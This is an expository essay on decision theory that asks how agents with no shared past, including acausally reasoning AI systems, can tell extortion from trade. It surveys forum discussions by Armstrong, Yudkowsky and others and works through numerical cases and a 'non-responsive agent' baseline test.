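# Baselines for telling extortion from trade between agents that share no status quo

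## Demands between agents that share no status quo

Extortion and trade often take the same form, in which one agent, the demander, makes its conduct depend on whether another agent, the target, gives it something. For example, a man will publish a woman's letters unless she pays him, and a shopkeeper will keep a coat unless the customer pays for it. The usual way to tell extortion from trade is to compare the outcome in which the target complies with a reference outcome, called the baseline. The proposal is extortion if complying leaves the target worse off than the baseline, and trade if it leaves the target at least as well off. If nobody had approached them, the woman would have kept both her money and her privacy, and the customer would have had the money but no coat.

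Whether a demand counts as extortion or trade then depends on the baseline, which in everyday life people mostly take from how things stood before the demand arrived. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, also consider agents that share no such past. Two agents may be too far apart for any signal to pass between them, or one may live long after the other, so each acts only on what it can work out about the other. The literature on distinguishing extortion from trade between such agents is small. Much of it consists of posts and comments on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and decision theory, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Many of the writers use "blackmail" for any extortion, whether or not it involves a secret.

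### Why an agent would refuse one and accept the other

*Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong 2013), a short forum post, compares two examples. In one, a former lover will publish letters that embarrass both parties unless he gets money. In the other, the owner of an object worth £9 to him turns down every offer of £10 or less. Both have committed to an action they would not take if they knew the other side would never comply. The owner, for example, loses 50p by rejecting £9.50. In both cases the other side would prefer that they had not made the commitment. Armstrong could not say formally what separates the two cases. When a commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked whether this was more than a choice about how to use a word, Armstrong answered that the aim was to design decision theories that resist blackmail "but that can get involved in negotiations". It is hard to see how a theory could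 do both if nothing meaningful separates blackmail from negotiation.

An agent that complies whenever complying beats the threatened alternative will pay anyone who can arrange a bad enough alternative. An agent that rejects every conditional proposal never pays an extortioner, but it also never buys anything. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on Tobias Baumann's website about risks of large-scale suffering, argues that the practical difference between extortion and trade is that giving in encourages others to make threats, while successful bargaining encourages them to make offers that benefit both sides. Meeting a $10,000 demand may therefore cost far more than that amount. The essay acknowledges that extortion and trade have the same basic payoff structure, and that the best attempts to separate them rely on a vague idea of a "default option".

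The argument from incentives applies even to an agent with no reputation, because others who can predict how it will respond can do so before it has ever given in to a demand.

### Influence without contact

LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes how two agents can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. The trade is "acausal" because neither agent's act causes anything on the other's side. An acausal demand also relies on mutual prediction, with no message or physical contact. The demander does, or refrains from doing, something in its own surroundings that the target cares about, and the target complies by doing something in its own surroundings that the demander values. Agents can care about events they will never witness; as *Acausal trade* points out, people already care about strangers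 in distant countries and about the long dead.

A prediction here is a conclusion about what another agent would do, drawn from a model of how it decides. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and compute 6288 + 1048, both show 7336, though nothing passes between them. A demander with a good model of the target's reasoning likewise reaches the same answer as the target, and would have reached a different one if the target had. The model need not be perfect. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that the same kind of problem arises when programmers can predict their program's choice with 90 per cent accuracy.

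The demander needs to predict the target's policy, the rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might face, such as "refuse threats, buy at fair prices". A commitment is a policy that an agent will follow even when, at the moment of acting, something else would serve it better. People commit themselves by signing contracts or staking their reputations. An agent that nobody can hear can do neither, so its commitments consist only in how it decides. One commenter under Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), which reports a model of Yudkowsky's, argued that a program's source code already settles what it will do, so there is no separate act of committing and nobody commits "first". Another replied that an agent can still adopt a policy it did not have an hour earlier.

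How a target responds to a demand depends a good deal on whether it chooses acts or policies. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects from the present moment on. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that trades on the stock market and a researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher also has a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program wires the researcher $100 million within a day, and will release it only if quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that chooses between the policies "always pay" and "never pay" refuses, because the researcher would not release the virus if the agent's policy were never to pay.

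Such an agent is updateless. It chooses the policy that is best given its beliefs before any observations, and keeps to it even if it then observes the virus at work. Which prior beliefs it should use is a further question. In the words of LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, it behaves as if it had made all the commitments "which it would have liked to make". Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same result for their own closely related theory, using a demand for $1,000 backed by a threat of $1,000,000 in damage to each side. In this example, causal agents pay, and so do evidential agents, which choose whatever act would be the best news to receive.

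In both stories, the target loses little by refusing, because the demander acts only when it predicts payment. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits these theories with resisting "simple forms of blackmail". Harder cases arise when the demander also chooses by policy and commits to harming whoever refuses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's code and finds no obvious solution. The target's refusal may deter the demander, but the demander's commitment may just as plausibly make the target pay. Choosing by policy also does not settle which proposals to refuse. Refusing all of them is a poor policy for an agent that will sometimes meet a seller, because it would miss worthwhile trades.

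### What stands in for "before"

In response to Armstrong's puzzle, Kennaway wrote that the zero point is objectively the state of things before the negotiation. The man with the letters takes that state away, while the seller leaves it in place and adds an option. Armstrong replied that people rarely agree on the zero point, especially after long dealings, and that a lot of law exists to specify it through ownership and contract. His later post *Extortion and trade negotiations*, which draws extortion as a decision tree with a default branch, adds that implicit and explicit norms often specify it too.

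Norms can also shift the baseline. A comment on the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests that "do nothing" is the natural default between people because most people never interact. But a bystander who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond looks like an extortioner, even though he threatens only to do nothing.

Agents that only predict each other lack the usual baselines and have no obvious substitute for them. They exchange no messages, so the situation just before the first message can't serve as a baseline. They also share no court or custom that settles who owns what. Reputation, retaliation and outside enforcement help keep norms in force among people, but these agents can't count on them. According to LessWrong, none of the three is available in truly acausal dealings.

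Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Armstrong's post, questioned the appeal to the past even for agents who do meet. Suppose a landslide is already closing on someone's uninsured country house before the talks begin. Things are then getting worse for reasons unrelated to the talks. Nesov asked what distinguishes the landslide from the opponent's decision algorithm. Between neighbours, one could at least try to name the day the threat began. An acausal demander may have been disposed to do harm for as long as it has existed, and to the target that disposition is one more fact about the world.

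Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) is more hopeful. Critch argues that agents out of contact can each reason about which norms other reasoning agents would endorse, much as moral philosophers do, and so could come to share norms. A likely candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skins, garden fences and national borders, which an agent should cross only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under that norm, the baseline would be being left alone inside one's boundary. But Critch defers the full argument for the norm and expects civilisations to disagree internally about what the norms are. Applying the norm also requires settling where one agent's domain ends, which may be the very point in dispute.

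Two agents that each have a baseline can still end up in conflict if their baselines differ. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AI systems that resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. Each counts a demand as bullying when it exceeds what a formula for fair division allows, but they use different formulas. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 document from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a simpler version in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 per cent before seeing that the other has done the same.

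### The letters case as an acausal demand

Suppose that publishing some letters would cost the demander 1 and the target 10, and that the demander wants 4 to keep them private. In the ordinary version the demander sends a note. In the acausal version nobody sends anything:

1. The demander models the target and works out whether it would pay 4 on concluding that the letters will otherwise come out.
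2. If the modelled target pays, the policy "publish unless the target pays" is worth 4 to the demander. If the modelled target refuses, the same policy is worth −1, and keeping quiet is worth 0.
3. The target, having heard nothing, reasons about what an agent in the demander's position would do and concludes that it may well hold that policy.
4. The target may take the demander's policy as given and pay 4 to avoid losing 10. Or it may choose its own policy with an eye to what the demander will predict, and refuse.

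*The Blackmail Equation* lists all the policies open to the demander in a similar story about a baron and a countess. The baron can always reveal their affair, never reveal it, reveal it only if she pays, or reveal it unless she pays. Only the last policy earns him anything, and only because the countess treats his policy as a fact she cannot influence.

In the acausal letters case, "before the demand" can only mean earlier in the order of reasoning, where one conclusion comes before another if the second depends on it. Kokotajlo likewise says that, for commitments in general, "first" and "later" do not refer to clock time, because each agent learns about the other along its own subjective timeline. A target that settles its policy without first working out what the demander will do is earlier than the demander in this order, even if it lives a thousand years later. If each has modelled the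 other, it is unclear which came first, and there may be no stage in the reasoning at which the letters were simply safe.

The target also cannot be sure that the demander exists. If it assigns probability p to the demander's existence and takes the demander's policy as given, it loses 10p on average by refusing and 4 by complying, whether or not the demander exists. Complying is therefore better only if p is above 0.4. The payoffs below are for the case where both agents are certain to exist.

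### Five numerical cases

The rival baselines can be compared on the letters case and four others. The cases are invented, except for the sale, which adapts an example from Armstrong's forum discussion in which an object is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to the buyer. The £900 asking price is new. Each pair of numbers gives the demander's payoff first and the target's second.

| Case | Set-up | Target refuses, demander carries out its condition | Target pays | Demander holds back without payment |
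|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | The demander can publish letters and asks 4 to keep them private | −1, −10 | +4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| River | The demander can divert a river and asks 4 to desist | +2, −10 | +4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Altered demander | As in the letters case, but the demander first pays 3 to become an agent that gains 2 from publishing | −1, −10 | +1, −4 | −3, 0 |
| Fence | The target's fence blocks the demander's road; the demander can remove it and asks 4 to leave it | +2, −10 | +4, −4 | 0, 0 |
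| Sale | The seller can keep an object and asks £900 for it | 0, 0 | +£891, +£100 | −£9, +£1,000 |

In the sale, the seller carries out the condition by keeping the object and holds back by handing it over for nothing. The zeros are a bookkeeping convention, not a baseline. They mark the state in which the letters are private, the river is in its bed, the fence is standing, the object is with the seller, and no money has been spent.

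The altered demander has already spent its 3 whether or not it publishes, so its total from publishing is 2 − 3 = −1, the same as in the letters case. But without payment it now prefers to publish, which leaves it 2 better off than keeping quiet, whereas the original demander is 1 better off keeping quiet. The river and fence cases have identical numbers and differ only in their history, because the target put up the fence that stands in the demander's way.

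## Why the definition of extortion needs a baseline

Armstrong's decision tree breaks an attempt at extortion into at most three moves:

1. The demander either leaves matters alone, which produces the default outcome, or makes a threat.
2. After a threat, the target surrenders or resists. Surrender ends the game.
3. If the target resists, the demander carries out the threat or drops it.

Armstrong then adds conditions on how the two sides rank these outcomes. Surrender must be the demander's best outcome, since otherwise the threat has no point. A true threat also requires that the target prefer the default to surrender, and that the demander prefer both the default and dropping the threat to carrying it out. A true threat is extortion only if carrying it out would also be worse for the target than the default.

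Armstrong's condition about harm to the target separates extortion from haggling. He describes trade negotiations as a series of threats in which each side threatens to walk away unless the other accepts an offer. A seller who walks away leaves the buyer where she would have been if they had never talked, while the man leaves the woman worse off than if they had never talked when he publishes the letters.

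The table below applies the conditions to the letters case, with private letters as the default, and to a version of the sale in which the buyer has offered £500 and the seller threatens to keep the object unless she pays £900. Dropping the threat means selling for £500, which is worth £491 to the seller and £500 to the buyer.

| Condition | Letters | Sale, if the default is no deal | Sale, if the default is a deal at £500 |
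|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender is the demander's best outcome | Yes: 4 | Yes: £891 | Yes: £891 |
| Surrender is worse for the target than the default | Yes: −4 against 0 | No: £100 against 0 | Yes: £100 against £500 |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the demander than dropping it | Yes: −1 against 0 | Yes: 0 against £491 | Yes: 0 against £491 |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the demander than the default | Yes: −1 against 0 | No: 0 against 0 | Yes: 0 against £491 |
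| Carrying out the threat is worse for the target than the default | Yes: −10 against 0 | No: 0 against 0 | Yes: 0 against £500 |

In both versions of the sale, the seller makes the same demand and each side places the same value on each outcome. The demand is extortion if the two would otherwise have dealt at £500, and haggling if they would otherwise not have dealt at all.

The condition about harm to the target adds little to the others. A target has reason to surrender only if surrendering is better than the threatened outcome, so if surrender is already worse than the default, the threatened outcome must be worse still. Any true threat that gives the target a reason to surrender is therefore extortion, and the tree reduces to the usual question of whether complying leaves the target below the baseline.

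These conditions don't concern fairness. Armstrong points out that people can extort fair treatment, and that many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default.

### Disputes over the default

Armstrong considers the model clear but thinks extortion is hard to identify in real life, largely because people disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans saw the default as a Cuba without nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union was recklessly violating. The Soviet Union saw the default as countries being free to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Against that default, practically nothing either side demanded could count as extortion.

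A pay dispute raises the same problem with lower stakes. Management wants to cut pay, and the unions object that the company has a long-standing policy of paying decently. Management answers that the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means declining pay. After some bargaining the two sides reach a rough agreement, and Armstrong asks whether that agreement is now the default for the next round.

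Armstrong also imagines two people who must trade food and water with each other or die. Without a trade, both die, but neither would ever let that happen. He asks whether an outcome that will never realistically occur can be the default, or whether the default should be a trade just large enough to keep both alive. The choice matters because, compared with death, giving almost any amount of food for the water is a good deal.

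Armstrong thinks it matters more that a default is known than that it is exactly right, because people who know it can adjust their expectations. This helps a union and a management that meet every year more than it helps agents that cannot tell each other which default they have picked.

### Defining extortion by its cost to the demander

In the comments on his 2013 post, Armstrong called establishing the default "a tricky task, and a contentious one", and wrote that he had hoped to distinguish threats from offers without one. A natural test is whether carrying out the threat would hurt the person who makes it. Publishing the letters hurts the man who holds them, so his only reason to do it is to make the woman pay.

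The idea is much older than the forum discussions. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Ellsberg observed that carrying out a threat is usually costly or irrational, so the threatener has to make the threat plausible enough for the victim to believe.

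Armstrong found two features in both of his examples, and together they amount to a definition of this kind. The demander would not act if it were sure that the target would never comply, and the target would prefer that there were no commitment.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that one will do something harmful to the other side that one would "otherwise not be interested in". For example, Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Under this definition, her announcement is a threat as long as the advertisements bring her no other benefit. If they also won her $150 worth of customers, she would want to run them anyway, and the same announcement would no longer count as a threat.

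The cost of carrying out a threat matters in practice because it can affect how the target should respond. A commenter in one forum thread compared two people who hold a woman's letters. The first has been offered $100,000 for them by a newspaper and offers to sell them to her for $50,000. The second would have to pay to get them published. If she commits to refusing, the second has nothing to gain by threatening her, but the first will sell to the newspaper. The commenter thought that both were blackmailing her in the ordinary sense of the word, but that she should respond to them differently.

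So whether someone would lose by carrying out a threat may matter for how to respond, without determining whether the threat is extortion. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* gave a blunter example, in which a man who enjoys blowing up cars demands $10,000 to spare yours. He would rather blow it up than not, so he loses nothing by carrying out the threat, but it is hard to call his demand anything but extortion.

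The definition is also too broad, as Armstrong showed in a comic story accompanying his 2013 post. It opens with a clear case of extortion. A Baron and a Countess are lovers, and the Baron gives their letters to an acolyte with orders to publish them unless the Countess hands over a priceless vase. Publication would embarrass the Baron too, so the order makes sense only as a way to get the vase.

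The Countess then acquires the left sandal of a winged pair, which is nearly worthless without the right. The Baron remembers seeing the right sandal in a shop and hurries to buy it, meaning to sell it to her at an inflated price. This meets the definition of extortion, even though he is only buying something to resell. Buying a sandal he has no use for makes sense only if she will pay him for it, and she would prefer that he left it in the shop, because she would then buy it herself.

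It then turns out that the Baron already owns the shop and has ordered that everything in it go to charity. He rushes home and cancels the donation. Again his only reason is the effect on the Countess, but all he has done is decide to keep his own property. When a puppy chews up the sandal, he commissions a new one from the god Hephaestus, who will then be too busy for a while to make one for the Countess.

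Finally, the Baron fixes a minimum price. He has spent the equivalent of 19.98 silver pieces and resolves to accept no less than 20. To bind himself, he orders the acolyte to kill his prize kangaroo if he doesn't get it. He would still make a profit at 19.99, so the commitment makes sense only if it gets the Countess to pay more, and she would prefer that he had not made it. Shops that refuse to haggle make a similar commitment. On his way to meet her, the Baron considers giving her the sandal as a present but decides against it. Armstrong asks whether that decision is also blackmail.

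One possible repair is to count only what the demander loses by carrying out the threat, not what they spent preparing it. Buying or commissioning the sandal would no longer count against the Baron. But his minimum price still would, because turning down 19.99 for a sandal he doesn't want leaves him worse off than selling it.

Whether an act leaves someone worse off depends on what one compares it with. In the sale, keeping the object leaves the seller £491 worse off than accepting £500, but £9 better off than giving it away. Similarly, whether the altered demander gains or loses by publishing depends on whether one counts what it spent on changing itself. A definition based on whether the act leaves the demander worse off therefore needs a reference outcome for the demander, even if it doesn't include one for the target.

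The definition also needs a baseline for the target. Part of Armstrong's definition is that the target wishes the demander had made no commitment, and the Countess can judge that only if she knows what would have happened instead. She might have bought the sandal at the shop's price if the Baron had stayed at home, or she might have had no chance to buy it because another customer had bought it first.

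### Defining a threat by the reason behind it

Another approach looks at why the demander would do the harmful thing. It comes from readers of the role-play fiction that Yudkowsky writes with other authors on an internet forum. *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* (Kwa, 2022) lists "Rational actors don’t respond to threats" among the ideas from this fiction that deserve an essay. It is less clear what counts as a threat in the fiction. A commenter on Kwa's post, who was far into the longest story, had come to see the refusal of threats as a considered philosophical position, but wrote that the story had not yet fully explained it. The definition that follows is therefore a reconstruction by forum commenters, and Yudkowsky may not share it.

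One reader suggested that a threat is a plan to minimise, on purpose, what someone else values. Another asked what "on purpose" could mean for a program, since source code "just does stuff". A third answered that an agent does something harmful on purpose if it does it only because the other side disvalues it. Suppose an agent builds an interstellar highway through an inhabited planet because that is the fastest route. It is not threatening the inhabitants, even if they mind very much. It would be threatening them if it chose that route only because they mind, and would otherwise have gone around the planet.

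To apply this version, we only need to work out what the program would do if the target's preferences were different, so we don't have to look for an intention inside it. In the letters case, the demander would stay quiet if the target did not care about the letters, since it would lose 1 by publishing and the target would have no reason to pay. In the river and fence cases, the demander would gain 2 by going ahead whether or not the target minded, so neither demand is a threat.

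The problem arises in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Yudkowsky's fiction recommends rejecting unfair splits some of the time. If the proposer asks for 6 out of 10 units, for example, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than 5, so offering an even split would have been better.

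A commenter objected that the responder's only reason to reject is to penalise the proposer. Rejection costs the responder 4 units, and the responder chooses it because the proposer will mind losing 6. That looks like a threat under the reconstructed definition, yet the fiction presents it as sound bargaining. The reader who had explained "on purpose" admitted they couldn't tell whether it counted. The game is set up so that both players want the money, which makes it hard to say what the responder would do if the proposer didn't want it.

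Other readers tried to defend the distinction. One suggested that insisting on half is no threat, or at most a borderline one, because it still allows both players the best result that rational players could coordinate on. Another guessed that Yudkowsky was using a definition in which fair actions do not count as threats. Both readers were then using the even split as the default. In the sale, a seller who turns down £500 because the object is worth £1,000 to the buyer is either threatening her or bargaining hard, depending on what price would have been fair.

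A definition from the 2010 discussion, in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, combines intent and harm. The demander offers the target two harmful options, one of them selected to be less harmful so that the target will choose it. "Harmful" already implies a comparison with some third outcome. The commenter who proposed this definition also saw that a demander can hide its intent by reporting that someone else plans to hurt the target, then asking for money to cover the expense of preventing it.

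### Reading the difference off the payoffs

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, the post that began the same discussion, argues that the default is no longer possible once a demand has arrived, so it would be better to tell extortion from trade by the payoffs of the outcomes that remain. The distinction is still needed, because without it a neighbour who refrains from blowing up your car would be giving you a gift. The post suggests that "blackmail" may only be a name for the decision to refuse. One commenter nevertheless proposed a formal definition that doesn't mention a default.

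Agent 1 can do A or B, and agent 2 can do C or D. Agent 1 announces that it will do A if agent 2 does C, and B if agent 2 does D. In the letters case, A is publishing, B is keeping quiet, C is refusing to pay and D is paying. Four things hold whether the announcement is an offer or blackmail:

- Agent 2 would rather that agent 1 did B than A.
- Agent 2 would rather do C than D, if nothing depended on it.
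- Agent 1 would rather that agent 2 did D than C.
- Both agents prefer B and D together to A and C together.

Whether the announcement is an offer or blackmail depends on which option agent 1 prefers. If it would rather do A, the announcement is an offer, because agent 1 gives something up by doing B. If it would rather do B, the announcement is blackmail, because agent 1 is asking for something in return for what it wanted to do anyway.

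The definition classifies only the letters case, out of the five numerical cases, as blackmail. The seller would rather keep the object than give it away. The demanders in the river and fence cases would rather go ahead than hold back, and so would the demander that has altered itself. Under this definition, an agent could therefore turn its blackmail into an offer by first changing its own preferences. The definition also cannot distinguish the river case from the fence case, because a payoff table contains no history.

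This is in effect the cost definition, with the demander's cost written as a preference for B over A. It always compares carrying out the condition with holding back for nothing. Under this definition, the Baron's minimum price is not extortion, provided the sandal is worth anything to him, because he would rather keep it than give it away. One reader asked what a preference for A over B means when the value of A may depend on whether agent 2 does C or D. The proposal assumes that the value of A does not depend on this.

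A more serious reply was that the definition makes punishing crime a form of blackmail. A state would rather not pay for prisons, and it wants people to obey the law. A would-be thief wants to steal but also wants to stay out of prison. When the state announces that it will imprison thieves, it meets all the definition's conditions for blackmail.

One answer in the 2010 discussion was that this might not be a problem. Another was to call everything that fits the definition a threat, and to reserve "blackmail" for threats that social conventions do not legitimise. This would at least explain the default in terms of social conventions, or perhaps ethics. Someone else proposed that the harm in blackmail must be unprovoked, which would exempt punishment. But whether a harm is unprovoked depends on what came before it, and payoffs alone do not include that information.

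A later comment in the same discussion took its baseline from game theory. It starts with a game that has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player would gain by changing its own choice alone. One player then gets the chance to make a credible threat. If the threat leaves that player better off than in the equilibrium and the other player worse off, the threatener is being "too pushy". The example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, with an added bomb that would kill everyone. The player with the bomb can defect while forcing the other to cooperate.

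In the letters case, the demander stays quiet and the target pays nothing in the equilibrium without a threat, so demanding 4 is too pushy. In the river case, the demander diverts the river in equilibrium and the target loses 10, so both are better off if the target pays 4. The commenter had no suggestion for games with several equilibria, which include most bargaining. Even where the method works, it still relies on a baseline, the equilibrium, which differs from Armstrong's default in that the players can calculate it from the game instead of having to agree on it.

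### Armstrong's result

The comments under Armstrong's post reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Armstrong compared "pay your taxes, and the police will protect you from criminals" with "pay your taxes, and the police won't smash up your shop". He treated the outcomes of paying and of not paying as the same in both cases, so that only the assumed zero point makes the first an offer and the second a threat. When Kennaway insisted that the zero point was plain in every example, Armstrong brought up the cancelled donation, where the Baron still (barely) legally owns the sandal but is the one changing the status quo. Kennaway replied that the Countess had never owned the sandal, so whatever the Baron was doing, perhaps cornering a market, it wasn't blackmail. This judgment depends on choosing ownership as the baseline.

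Another commenter offered a definition that starts from a status quo and counts a demand as blackmail if it removes that outcome and leaves the target only worse ones. The commenter doubted that anyone could define blackmail without something like a status quo. Armstrong agreed that he was "having great trouble defining blackmail without a status quo". Kennaway asked why this was a problem, since any border looks blurry up close and people still draw borders. Armstrong replied that it wasn't necessarily a problem, but it was an interesting result.

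## What the demander would do to an agent that never responds

If a definition of extortion needs a baseline, agents with no shared past need one that they can work out by reasoning alone. One proposal is to imagine the demander facing a target, often called a rock by forum writers, whose behaviour never changes, whatever anyone threatens or offers. Nobody gains anything by threatening a rock, so if the demander would still do the harmful thing to one, it must have some other reason.

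The test has four steps:

1. Replace the target with a non-responsive agent, which always does what the target would do if nothing depended on it. In the letters case, this agent never pays.
2. Work out the demander's best act when it faces this agent.
3. Value the result by the real target's utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is for the target. A rock doesn't mind who reads its letters, but the real target does.
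4. Compare that value with what the real target gets by complying.

As a formula, let u(a, t) be the demander's payoff and v(a, t) the target's payoff when the demander does a and the target does t. Let r be the fixed behaviour of the non-responsive agent, and let b be the act that makes u(b, r) as large as possible. Then:

baseline = v(b, r)

The demand is extortion if complying gives the target less than v(b, r), and trade otherwise. In the letters case, the demander would keep quiet if the target would never pay, so the baseline is 0. Complying gives the target −4, so the demand is extortion.

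This calculation doesn't refer to an earlier state of affairs. The target needs to know only what the demander wants and can do, which any agent that can predict the demander must already know.

### Where the test comes from

The idea appears mostly in forum comments, though the legal scholar Einer Elhauge proposed a similar test for the law in 2016. An early version came from a commenter in the 2010 discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, who suggested asking what the other player would do if it did not model you as able to respond to incentives, and wondered whether this was what people mean by a "default".

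The commenter applied the idea to the bystander who wants $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. The demand is blackmail if the bystander is a decent person who would save the child even with no prospect of payment. It is trade if the bystander is Clippy, the forum's stock example of an AI that cares only about paperclips, because Clippy would let the child drown unless it expected payment. The demand therefore looks more acceptable when the bystander has a worse character.

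One reply was that an agent incapable of responding to incentives "is not a well-defined agent", because nobody has said what it does instead. In a related comment, someone asked which option counts as not responding, since a person might give away $1,000 by default. If the non-responsive agent in the letters case always paid 4, the baseline would be −4, and paying 4 would no longer leave the target below it. Step 1 deals with this by adding the assumption that the agent does what the target would do if nothing depended on it, but someone could also imagine an automated rock that offers money whenever it is threatened.

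Yudkowsky used the same idea in 2013, in the comments under Armstrong's post. Armstrong had tried to make the two kinds of proposal harder to tell apart by making the extortion milder and the sale harsher. The man with the letters might ask only for an evening's conversation before handing them back. A seller whose bauble can save a civilisation from certain death might refuse any price below 99.9 per cent of the civilisation's total wealth.

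Yudkowsky answered that the request for a conversation is still blackmail. If the man loses something by publishing, he "would not bother" in a world where the woman ignores such threats. Yudkowsky thought the bauble raises a different problem, which is how to divide the gains from trade. The test also classifies the sale as trade. If a civilisation never buys anything, the seller keeps the bauble and everyone dies, so even the harshest price leaves the buyers above the baseline.

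Yudkowsky suggested that if a fair price were half the civilisation's value, a rational buyer would probably refuse to pay noticeably more than half. He also wanted a definition of blackmail that works without commitments, and thought rational agents should not need commitments. Armstrong replied that other options can play the same role as a commitment. He asked where aggressive negotiation ends and the division of gains begins if each side could have built, or not built, various things that help or harm the other.

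### The green car

The comparison with a rock appears most directly in a reply to another of Armstrong's examples. Agent A signs a contract to make a car for agent B for £100. The contract doesn't specify the colour. B much prefers black but sees no need to write it down, since black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150. A then credibly commits to painting the car green, at a huge loss, unless B pays an extra £10. Armstrong asked whether this was blackmail, and whether it would matter if green paint were somewhat cheaper but still expensive.

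One commenter called the threat blackmail because A would not make it if A believed B ignored such threats, and would have no motive to use green paint "if B were a rock". Counting only the price and the paint, A makes £99 on a black car and loses £50 on a green one, so A would paint the car black for a customer who never pays extra. The baseline is therefore a black car for £100, and paying £110 leaves B £10 below it.

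The commenter added that the price of green paint makes no difference unless it is negative. Another reader corrected this, pointing out that only the difference between the two prices matters. If green paint cost only 50p, A would save money by using it, and the threat would not be blackmail. In that case the baseline is a green car, and B is better off paying £10 for a black one if the colour is worth more than £10 to B.

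So the test depends on which paint A would rather use, not on how strongly A prefers it. With black at £1, green at £1.01 gives the same result as green at £150, while green at 99p reverses it. A target that slightly misjudges the demander's costs can therefore get the baseline completely wrong. In the letters case, the baseline is 0 if the demander loses 0.01 by publishing and −10 if it gains 0.01.

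Armstrong put the example to Richard Kennaway, who had argued that the zero point is plain in every ordinary case. Kennaway didn't find it difficult. He replied that the parties had agreed on £100, both could reasonably presume that the car would be black, and A was breaking the contract. The rock test agrees with him here, but the two approaches can give different answers. A reader asked whether A might have some green paint that was about to go bad, and not want to spend £9 driving to the shop for black. If so, A would use the green paint on any customer's car, and under the rock test the extra £10 is an ordinary price for extra trouble. Under Kennaway's approach, B could still presume a black car and A would still be breaking the contract.

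The same discussion related the test to the idea that carrying out a threat leaves the blackmailer worse off. One participant objected that this loss is irrelevant. Another answered that it is only a proxy for the fact that the blackmailer would not otherwise carry out the threatened action. Suppose a person refuses to hand over a chicken unless they are paid $5. If they want to give the chicken away and withhold it only in the hope of getting $5, that is blackmail, and they would have no reason to withhold it from a robot that never pays or from someone who is broke. If they would rather keep the chicken, asking for $5 is normal trade.

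The cost definition lacked a reference outcome for the demander. The test supplies one, which is the result of the demander's best act when the target will not respond.

### The five cases

| Case | Demander's best act against a non-responsive agent | Baseline for the target | Target's payoff from complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Keep quiet (0, against −1) | 0 | −4 | Extortion |
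| River | Divert the river (2, against 0) | −10 | −4 | Trade |
| Altered demander | Publish (−1, against −3) | −10 | −4 | Trade |
| Fence | Remove the fence (2, against 0) | −10 | −4 | Trade |
| Sale | Keep the object (0, against −£9) | 0 | +£100 | Trade |

These results match those of the 2010 payoff-based definition, which depends on whether the demander would rather carry out its condition or hold back. But the test also works when the demander has more than two options, or when an option's value depends on what the target does, because it fixes the target's behaviour before comparing the demander's acts.

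The result for the river is the most disputable. A similar case came up in the same forum discussion as the green car. Someone has boarded up letters in a cave and wants, for other reasons, to divert a river, which would wash the entrance open. They offer not to divert it in exchange for a payment. One commenter judged that, with the right values, this is exactly a split of the gains from trade, but admitted that it would feel like extortion to most people.

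The commenter judged the case differently once the river had been moved. If the entrance is already crumbling and someone else would repair it for free, but the landowner won't let them unless the person in the letters pays, the commenter considers that blackmail. It is also blackmail under the test if blocking the repair brings the landowner no other benefit, because the landowner would then have no reason to block it if nobody was ever going to pay. The same person can therefore offer a trade before diverting the river and commit extortion afterwards, with the same letters at stake.

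People who think the river demand is extortion usually have a right in mind, such as the target's right to water that has always flowed past its land. In the fence case, a demander who asks for 4 in return for leaving the target's fence standing looks more like someone tolerating a nuisance for a fee. Yet both demanders would go ahead against an agent that never responds, so a test based only on the demander's preferences can't show that one is within its rights and the other isn't.

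In the altered-demander case, the result depends on when the non-responsive agent replaces the target. If the replacement happens after the demander has changed its preferences, the demander publishes the letters, so the demand is trade. If it happens before, the demander has no reason to spend 3 on changing its preferences and the letters stay private, so the demand is extortion.

The same question of timing arises when the demander's preparations don't change his preferences. Once the Baron in Armstrong's comic story has bought the winged sandal, he would keep it or sell it elsewhere if the Countess never responded to any offer, so his asking price counts as trade. If the test is applied before he goes to the shop, he would leave the sandal on the shelf. Whether that would be better for the Countess depends on whether a non-responsive Countess would still go and buy it. If "non-responsive"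 means that she ignores only the Baron, she would get the sandal at the shop's price, and his resale leaves her below that baseline. If it means that no price affects her, she would never get the sandal, and the resale may leave her better off.

### Harm that the demander would do anyway

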